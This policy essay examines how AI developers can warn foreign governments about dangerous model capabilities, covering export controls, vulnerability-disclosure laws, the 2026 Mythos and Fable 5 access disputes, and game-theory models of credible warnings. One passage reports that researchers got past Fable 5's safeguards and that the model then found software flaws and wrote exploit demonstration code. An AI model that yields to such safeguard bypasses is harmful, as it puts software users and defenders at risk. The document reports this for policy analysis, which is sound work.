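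In October 2023, several dozen security experts warned EU lawmakers in a letter that the draft Act would give many agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. They feared that agencies might use the list for surveillance, that someone might steal it, and that researchers might become less willing to report flaws.

Some evidence supports the worry in China's case. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how information from the ministry's database reaches bodies tied to China's civilian intelligence service, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the regulations might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day flaws, though it could not show that any particular attack began with a mandatory report.

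Defenders of the European law reply that attackers already have the flaws it covers, so protecting other users matters more than keeping those flaws secret. In exceptional cases, the national team can also delay passing a report on. This argument is a good one for flaws that attackers are using, but it doesn't justify the Chinese rule, which also covers flaws that no attacker has found. AI models can now find thousands of those.

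### Export controls

An *export control* is a rule that requires a licence to pass goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Export controls are the American prohibitions most likely to affect a warning, and they are more likely to apply if the warning contains more technical detail.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses, as well as "technology", meaning the information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or ricin. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues from the legal definitions that it makes no difference whether a scientist or a model produced the information.

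Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a US permanent resident. An American tester in Washington who emails controlled results to a British colleague in California has exported them to Britain. The rule can delay the assessment of a finding before anyone has considered warning a government, because many of the specialists who could assess it are foreign.

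The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover "technical data" about military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military use. Almost any transfer of such data to a foreigner needs the department's permission. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal talk with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might count as such a transfer. Just Security reports that when the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to get around their safeguards, every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category.

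The EAR are more lenient about warnings of software flaws. They control some technology for building hacking tools but exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair. This exemption should cover a report to a foreign government's response team, but it would not cover sending a working attack tool to a foreign intelligence service. New ways to break encryption are a harder case because the EAR also list code-breaking equipment and the unpublished know-how behind it.

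Neither set of rules covers everything a company might want to say. A statement that a model passed a dangerous threshold in a test probably contains no controlled information, because nobody could build anything from it. The EAR also exclude "published" information, so a company might need a licence to send a detailed finding privately to Brazil's health ministry but not to post it online, even though publication would be the worst choice for the most dangerous findings. ITAR has a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but it depends on specific channels, and lawyers dispute whether a company may use it to release technical data for the first time without permission.

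A licence can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, although both departments can grant multiyear permissions for repeated transfers to named recipients. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The government can tighten the rules much faster than a company can get a licence, as it did with an export-control letter on 12 June 2026, which the next section covers.

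### Classification, patents and the Logan Act

A developer's own finding is not normally classified. The executive order that governs most American secrets lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is information on the design of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is classified from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, so a model that worked out part of a weapon design could create classified information on a company's server.

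For other findings, the restrictions begin when the company works with the government. The threshold for covered models is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company that had learned the threshold could presumably still tell Ottawa what its model did in the company's own tests, but not how the NSA had rated it. Ottawa might want the NSA's rating most, because the NSA has no model to sell. As developers do more testing with intelligence agencies, they should keep separate records of what they knew beforehand, so that they can show which facts they are free to share.

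The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose a secrecy order on a patent application if publication might harm national security. The order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, and the government can renew it every year. Several thousand such orders are in force. The Act covers only patent applications, and a company that has just discovered a dangerous capability has little reason to file one. It could apply if the company wanted to patent a new method of attacking encryption, or a defence against one.

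The Logan Act of 1799 is the least likely to apply. It forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. A developer giving an ordinary safety warning intends neither. Prosecutors have brought only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. Prosecutors might invoke the Act if a company urged a foreign government to resist an American policy on AI, but they would face serious doubts about whether it is compatible with free speech.

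### When the NSA asked to read cryptography papers first

The government has tried to control private research on encryption before. Academic work grew quickly in the mid-1970s, and the NSA feared that foreign governments would learn from it how to protect their messages. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional engineering society that its conferences and publications might violate the arms-traffic rules. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other from inventors in Seattle who had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months.

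The legal case for compulsion was also weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the arms-traffic rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get a licence before publishing ideas on cryptography. The licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place, which American courts very rarely allow.

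The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a speech about the damage that open publication could do, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education then brought together a group of academics to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication, the agency would explain any changes it wanted, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but authors could still publish what they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm research.

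Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which rarely asked for changes. When it objected, it had little power to enforce its wishes. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet, and the government did not prosecute him.

This history is relevant to the NSA's reported 2026 request, which a later section covers, but two differences favour the agency today. First, a professor in 1981 could ignore the agency with few consequences, whereas a large developer may want government contracts and export licences. Second, the Justice Department's advice concerned publication. A company that sends technical details privately to a foreign ministry has a weaker free-speech argument, because courts have upheld licensing for private transfers of weapons know-how.

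### A worked example: briefing Canada

Suppose an American developer finds that an unreleased model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer wants to brief Canada's public health agency.

No law requires the developer to do so. Nobody has been harmed, so the finding is not a critical safety incident that must be reported to California, though it might belong in the next summary of risks from internal use. The federal framework is voluntary, and its test concerns cyber capabilities. The European AI Office would learn of the finding before a launch in Europe, but the Canadian government might never be told.

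Whether the company may brief Canada depends on what the briefing includes. In the simplest version, the company would give the test result, say that it has postponed the release, and advise Canada to make sure that firms selling made-to-order DNA screen their customers. Nobody could make a pathogen from this information, so the company probably needs no licence and could send the briefing the same day.

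Canadian scientists might then ask for the model's actual answers, to judge whether the method would work. If the answers contain unpublished production steps, the EAR apply. But Canada belongs to the Australia Group, and Bloomfield and colleagues explain that certain biological technology can be sent to the group's 43 members without a licence. Lawyers would have to check that this covers the particular pathogen, and check the nationality of everyone at the meeting, since a Brazilian scientist on the Canadian team could need separate permission. An exception for government biodefence work might help if the Canadians were cooperating with an American or allied programme and used the material only for official purposes.

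If the answers explain how to modify the pathogen for use as a weapon, the company falls under ITAR. ITAR's exemptions for Canada don't cover controlled information about biological agents, so the company would need the State Department's permission. Its American staff might also worry about an EAR provision that forbids them to assist with biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should not count as assistance, but they want the Commerce Department to say so.

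The other laws would hardly matter, because the company has not applied for a patent and is not intervening in a dispute between the US and Canadian governments. The finding is also not classified unless the company has mixed it with material from the government.

The company should therefore send the simple version immediately and add the answers once its lawyers have cleared them. It could save weeks by obtaining, before it has anything to report, a multiyear permission that names Canadian officials. Brazil's health ministry could get the simple version just as quickly, but the answers would probably need a licence. For a month or more, the ministry would have to decide whether to believe the company without the evidence Canada could examine.

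## What happens when the home government controls who is told?

In the Canadian example, the US government only had to grant or refuse a licence. It was much more involved in the case of Claude Mythos. In April 2026 it objected when Anthropic wanted to give the model to more organisations. On 12 June it barred foreigners everywhere from using the newest version, and Anthropic turned that version off worldwide.

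A government might receive three things, which accounts of the case often confuse. It can get *information* about what the model can do from a briefing or a published test. *Access* lets it run the model, for example to look for weaknesses in a central bank's own systems. The *list of flaws* contains the specific weaknesses the model has already found in other people's software. Most governments benefit from the list only when the software's makers fix those flaws.

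A government can have any of these without the others. In May the European Commission had information but no access. A ministry that had never heard of Mythos could still benefit from the list by installing a routine update.

### Anthropic picks the defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected defenders would use it to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

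Anthropic handled the flaws differently from the model, reporting them to the software's maintainers through coordinated disclosure. For many that had no patch yet, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the details. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, they can check that the company had them in April. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, was in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The maintainers had repaired it by the day of the announcement, so an agency in Dublin or Delhi could install the same patch as one in Washington.

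The only officials Anthropic mentioned talking to were American. It had briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and other senior officials beforehand, and the NSA received access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Britain's AISI also tested Mythos early.

### Warning a government while suing it

Anthropic was in court with the same government at the time. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "all lawful uses", and the company had refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that the company filed two federal lawsuits on 9 March accusing officials of illegal retaliation. A federal court in California granted Anthropic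 a preliminary injunction later that month, but the litigation continued.

The company kept talking to the administration anyway. Jack Clark called the quarrel a narrow contracting dispute and said "the government has to know about this stuff", according to The Standard's *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model*. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate. The Treasury was among the agencies that wanted to use Mythos.

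Some officials distrusted the company's motives. One told Axios that Anthropic was using its "cyber weapon" to win friends in the government, and that this was working. The suspicion is understandable, because officials needed the model that Anthropic was warning them about, so the warning gave the company leverage whether or not it intended this. But the lawsuit didn't stop the information from reaching the government. Even the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using the model while the department was trying to ban its maker.

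### The White House objects to a longer list

On 29 April The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve more users without degrading the government's own access. The Journal's report relied on unnamed sources, and The Next Web says Bloomberg confirmed it through an official who also spoke anonymously.

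An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in talks with the government about bringing in others. So Anthropic was already discussing its list with the administration, which had not yet put any export controls on its models.

The objection kept the list short only briefly. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Either the White House had relented or Anthropic had gone ahead without its approval.

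### Europe gets a briefing but no model

Euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May. No EU government had access to it, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, and Germany's central bank had urged the EU to demand access. Ireland's cyber agency therefore had no access either, even though many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said in The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) that European companies needed such models to protect themselves.

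The Commission's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that evening that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's "cyber capabilities and risks". He still wanted European companies to be able to test their own systems, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026).

A separate complaint concerned the list of flaws. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and governments use daily, and that no European institution could see the findings. Access to the model would not have solved this, because a government with Mythos could have searched for flaws itself but would not have received those that others had already found. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that by early June Anthropic had told its partners they could share their findings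 with outsiders, including regulators. A European bank supervisor could then learn of a flaw from an American software company without using the model.

Talks about access went slowly. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported this and a warning from Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier that the AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would then make sure it received access if necessary. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission a new model of its own.

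Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, and that weekend Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos*. An ENISA official confirmed in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that the agency could not yet use the model, although several headlines announced that the EU had gained access. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and on how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European bodies used it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

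Nearly eight weeks passed between the announcement and the offer. No export control prevented an earlier offer, so Anthropic and the Commission bear much of the responsibility for the delay, although the White House's objections may have made the company more cautious.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

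Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The requirement applied to Japan and India as well as China. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the requirement covered even its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

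The administration was acting on a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Amodei had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks.

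Semafor also reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this claim is much weaker because it comes from one unnamed person. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it, and notes that the letter itself was not public.

Anthropic said the government had misunderstood the Amazon report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested on the same tasks, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If this is right, the ban did not keep from China any capability that the Amazon report had shown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although others could repeat the tests. The results also don't rule out a more powerful way past the safeguards,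 which Anthropic expected someone to find eventually.

### A partial clearance, then a reversal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith, 2026). According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the permission covered the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A Japanese engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the Japanese government could not, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

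The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

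The end of the controls changed little at first for foreign users of Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other partners, including international ones. The EU had lost an offer of access in June, not access itself, and it still had to finish negotiating. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) nevertheless presumed that the EU would now regain access it had lost.

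The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributed the delay to long arguments over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions had complicated. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reported the news.

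By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. One unnamed person said AISI did not receive it either, even though AISI had been among the first foreign testers of the original. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to a programme that includes Mythos 5.1, so ENISA may have gained access since.

### Who received what

The table shows what governments had by the end of July 2026.

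| Government | Information | Access | List of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Briefings before the April announcement | NSA from April, then other agencies | Fixes, plus whatever its agencies found with the model |
| Britain | Its own test results | AISI from April | Fixes, plus anything AISI found |
| European Commission and ENISA | A briefing by 4 May | An offer at the end of May, not yet in effect | Fixes, and any findings that Glasswing partners chose to share |
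| Euro-area finance ministries | Published reports and what the Commission passed on | None in early May; Fable 5 from July | As for the Commission |
| Others, such as Japan and India | At least the published reports | Barred from both new models on 12 June; Fable 5 from July | Fixes, and any findings that partners chose to share |

The gap between governments was widest for access and narrowest for fixes, because a maintainer's patch normally reaches users in every country at once. In commitments published on 30 June, Anthropic said it would take part in a US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which may give American agencies a slight advantage by letting them learn of some flaws before a patch exists.

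### Did the limits make sense?

American officials wanted few users at first, with good reason. They hoped American companies and agencies could fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Giving more users access also raised the risk of a leak. A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the April announcement, The Next Web reported. A rival with access could also have distilled the model.

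These risks justify a short list of carefully vetted users, but they are a poor reason to choose those users by nationality. An allied government's testing institute may well protect a model better than the hundredth American company to receive it. The order of 12 June also worked against its purpose, because American defenders, like everyone else, lost access to the newest model for two weeks.

European officials said that they could not judge the threat without access to Mythos, but they could judge some of it from the test results that AISI had published. The Dutch cyber agency managed to issue a warning about the model in the spring. The allies had a stronger case when it came to finding flaws in particular software. A Spanish bank could not learn from any published test whether its own payment software contained a flaw that Mythos could find. To find out, it needed the model or somebody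 who would use it on the bank's behalf.

The bank also needed time. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that China's most advanced models were roughly six months behind those of the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. If the same gap applied to Mythos, defenders who started in April had until about October to prepare. On that very rough estimate, ENISA, which was testing by 10 September, had about a month left.

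Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it was unwise to rely on a single source of AI. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affect America's allies too. That may be true, but the allies had no say in how the administration balanced them. If they respond by buying models elsewhere, American developers will have fewer contacts through which to warn them.

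### How independent is the developer as a messenger?

In April Anthropic consulted the administration but decided for itself who could use Mythos. By the end of June it needed official approval for each group of users. Its feud with the Pentagon was not the only reason. Wingrove and Metz reported that in June OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

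Anthropic kept far more freedom over what it said. It had briefed the European Commission by early May, days after the White House's objection to a longer access list became public. On the evening of 12 June it publicly summarised the order and criticised it. Nothing in the accounts of the letter suggests that it barred the company from describing what its models could do.

But a company may withhold a warning even when no rule requires it to. The US government had shown that it could take Anthropic's best product off the market with one letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) pointed out that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in this position might well ask the US government before it briefs the EU. There is no evidence that Anthropic suppressed a warning for this reason,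 though outsiders would probably not find out if it had.

In its commitments of 30 June, Anthropic also promised to notify American officials quickly of serious misuse and to show them its threat reports before publication. Unless it makes similar promises to other governments, the United States will hear first. Foreign officials may also wonder how the NSA uses this early information. Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to help with offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

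A recipient government can best protect itself by asking for briefings, fixes and access separately. It can request briefings and fixes from the developer immediately, since neither required a US government decision in 2026. Access may require consent from both the developer and the US government. ENISA's experience suggests that negotiating the security terms alone can take months, so it would be sensible to settle them before the next dangerous model appears.

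## Why would a government believe a company's warning?

A government that cannot use an AI model has to decide how far to trust the company's account of it. The company knows more than the government and usually gains or loses from what the government does next. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this situation since the early 1980s, which help explain when a self-interested speaker can still tell a listener something useful.

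### How much a warning should change a government's mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. It will take precautions if it puts the chance above 30 percent, which makes sense if the precautions cost three-tenths of the harm they would prevent. Suppose also that the developer always warns the government when the model is dangerous, but warns with probability q when it isn't, perhaps because the developer profits from alarm or because its tests were wrong.

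In 1,000 such cases, 200 models are dangerous and 800 are harmless. If q is 0.5, the government hears 200 true warnings and 400 false ones. One warning in three is true, so its belief rises from 0.2 to 0.33 and it acts. If q is 0.8, it hears 640 false warnings alongside the 200 true ones. Its belief rises only to 200/840, or 0.24, and it does nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the general result:

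belief after a warning = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| q | True warnings | False warnings | Belief after a warning | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 200 | 640 | 0.24 | No |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 0.20 | No |

The government stops acting once its estimate of q passes about 0.58. An honest company with a reputation for exaggeration therefore gets the same response as a company that really exaggerates.

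Suppose an independent institute tests the model after a warning at q = 0.8. The test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Among the 840 warnings, it is positive for 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 64 of the 640 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the government's belief that the model is dangerous from 0.24 to 180/244, or about 0.74, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.03.

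Nearly all of the increase in the government's belief here comes from the test. Without any warning, the same positive result would have raised that belief from 0.2 to 0.69. The warning mainly helps the institute decide which model to test first. But the calculation is valid only if the tester's errors are independent of the company's. If the company picks the tester or supplies the data, both may be wrong in the same cases, which would make the test result much weaker evidence.

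### Cheap talk

In the example, q is fixed, but a company can choose how often to warn. If it gains whenever the government acts, and the government acts on every warning, the company does best by always warning. Then q rises to 1 and the government learns nothing from a warning. This is the basic problem with *cheap talk*, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check.

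Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who knows the sender's bias and then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible truths into segments and reveals only which segment the truth is in.

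Suppose danger can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants measures exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them stricter by 0.1, because stricter measures would burden its rivals. The government can't trust an exact figure, because the company would always add a little. But two vague messages can work: "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The government responds to each message by setting measures at the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that finds a danger of exactly 0.3 would like measures of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower than 0.3, the company prefers the response to "low", and if it is higher, the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted measures stricter by 0.25 or more, the government could learn nothing from its messages.

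Crawford and Sobel showed that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In this example, "low" covers a much narrower range than "high", so a reassurance from a company that favours strict rules is more informative than a warning.

Developers differ from the sender in the model in several ways. They issue warnings year after year, so governments can compare old warnings with what happened, which gives developers a reason not to exaggerate. This works better for software flaws than for forecasts, which may take years to check. A foreign government may also misjudge the company's bias, whereas the receiver in the model knows the sender's. The sender also knows the truth, but a developer has only test results, so a sincere warning can be wrong. Developers can often show evidence rather than just make claims.

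### What a company leaves out

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories of direct communication are about either *cheap talk*, in which a speaker can lie without direct penalty, or *verifiable disclosure*, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal them but not misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration or an advertising law would expose a lie. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is bad. A salesman with an excellent product reveals everything so that the buyer does not take it for a mediocre one. The salesman with the next best product then has the same reason to speak, and so does each one after him. Eventually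 only salesmen with the worst products have no reason to speak, so the buyer can infer from silence that a product is one of the worst.

A company's goals affect which safety test results it has reason to withhold. If it is selling a model to a health ministry, the ministry should suspect that any missing tests went badly. Missing tests may have been reassuring if the company is campaigning for strict rules.

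Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. A foreign ministry usually can't, because it doesn't know which tests the company ran. Suppose that in the same 1,000 cases, companies publish reassuring results and hide alarming ones. If every company has tested its model, only the 200 with dangerous models stay silent, so the ministry can conclude that a silent company's model is dangerous. If half the companies have run no test, the silent ones include all 200 with dangerous models and 400 with harmless ones, so silence raises the ministry's estimate of the chance of danger only to one in three.

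Unlike the salesman, a company may also have good reasons to stay silent, such as export controls or an unpatched flaw. Governments could get closer to Milgrom's conditions by asking for a list of every test the company ran, even without the results. The list would be of little help to an attacker, but someone with access to the company's records would have to confirm that it was complete.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of these. A minister who sees five striking results in a half-hour briefing should likewise assume the company chose them from a longer list.

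### Investors are listening too

A public warning reaches a company's investors as well as governments. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less credible. Their model has two possible truths, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience. To be credible to one audience in private, the speaker must gain from being honest with that audience whichever truth holds, while in public it only has to gain from the two audiences combined.

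The invented figures below show how much better off a developer would be if it told the truth than if it lied.

| Audience | If the danger is real | If there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| A government | +2 | −1 |
| Investors who fear danger | −1 | +2 |
| Both, in public | +1 | +1 |

In private, a developer would be tempted to alarm the government when there was no danger and to reassure investors when there was, so neither should believe what it says. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the temptations cancel out and both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline", and one of their examples is a firm that wants to look rich to its lenders and poor to its trade union.

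Investors may take danger as a sign of a powerful product. Suppose honesty with the government is worth +2 to the developer if the danger is real and +1 if it is not, while honesty with investors is worth +1 and −2. The developer would be honest with the government in private. A public statement reaches both audiences, so honesty is worth +3 if there is danger and −1 if there is none, and the developer would raise a false alarm. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion". Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between the sender and the first receiver.

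It is hard to tell which kind of investor AI companies have. On 30 November 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay warning that AI was surpassing people in one field after another. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the shares rose more than 10 percent that day. The shares had fallen the week before, and other news was moving the market, so the essay may not have caused the rise. But there is no sign that investors punished the company for the warning.

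The model treats the two audiences' decisions as separate, but for AI developers they are connected. Investors care a great deal about what governments do, and the export-control letter of June 2026 gave them good reason to. Private briefings can also leak, so a company may speak in them as if investors were listening. A government can still learn something by asking for a private briefing and comparing it with the public version. If the private one is much calmer, the public warning was probably meant for another audience.

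### Why sincere concern is not enough

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gives a reason why a government might not believe a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe. He studied mediators who urge one side in a dispute to make a concession, warning that the other side will otherwise fight.

In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig's warning was true, but his sympathies were with Britain, and he would have had reason to say the same if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was on Serbia's side, so it would gladly have told him if NATO was bluffing.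 (Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant.)

In Kydd's model, the mediator has some information about whether the opponent will fight and is worse off if war breaks out. A neutral mediator who only wants peace will always say that the opponent is ready to fight, because a frightened listener concedes more, which makes war less likely. The listener knows this and ignores the advice. To be credible, the mediator must favour the listener enough to be willing to say "you can stand firm" when that is true, but not so much that it would say so even when it is false.

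A developer that cares only about preventing catastrophe is in much the same position as the neutral mediator. It fails at what it cares about most if Brazil ignores a real danger, but loses very little if Brazilian hospitals spend a fortune on needless precautions. The developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and Brazil should discount its warnings somewhat, even if Brazil is sure that the company sincerely wants to prevent catastrophe.

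A more believable messenger would share the cost of a false alarm. The security chief of a Brazilian bank would meet that condition, because the bank would have to pay for any precautions he recommended, but he has probably never seen the model. Kydd found the same difficulty with mediators, because the people who know one side well have often come to share its views. A testing institute such as Britain's AISI avoids this problem because it works for the government that needs the answer.

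Kydd's assumptions only loosely fit a developer reporting its own findings, because his mediator has nothing to sell and reports on an opponent who decides whether to fight. They fit better when a company carries messages between governments. An American developer that told Beijing Washington was serious about some threat would be in Haig's position, and Chinese officials would have reason to respond as Galtieri did.

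### What developers stand to gain

In these models, the listener has to know what the speaker wants. Developers have at least four interests that could distort a warning, and not all of them are reasons to exaggerate.

A warning about a dangerous capability can help or hurt a company's sales. A warning that a model can break into every major operating system is also an advertisement to anyone who has to defend those systems, as American agencies' interest in Mythos showed. But a hospital choosing an AI system may avoid a company whose products sound dangerous, and a government may ban those products.

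Regulation can help a large company if its rivals find the rules harder to follow. An audit that costs $10 million is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. This gives the biggest developers a reason to favour costly safety rules, and to describe the danger in ways that make such rules seem necessary.

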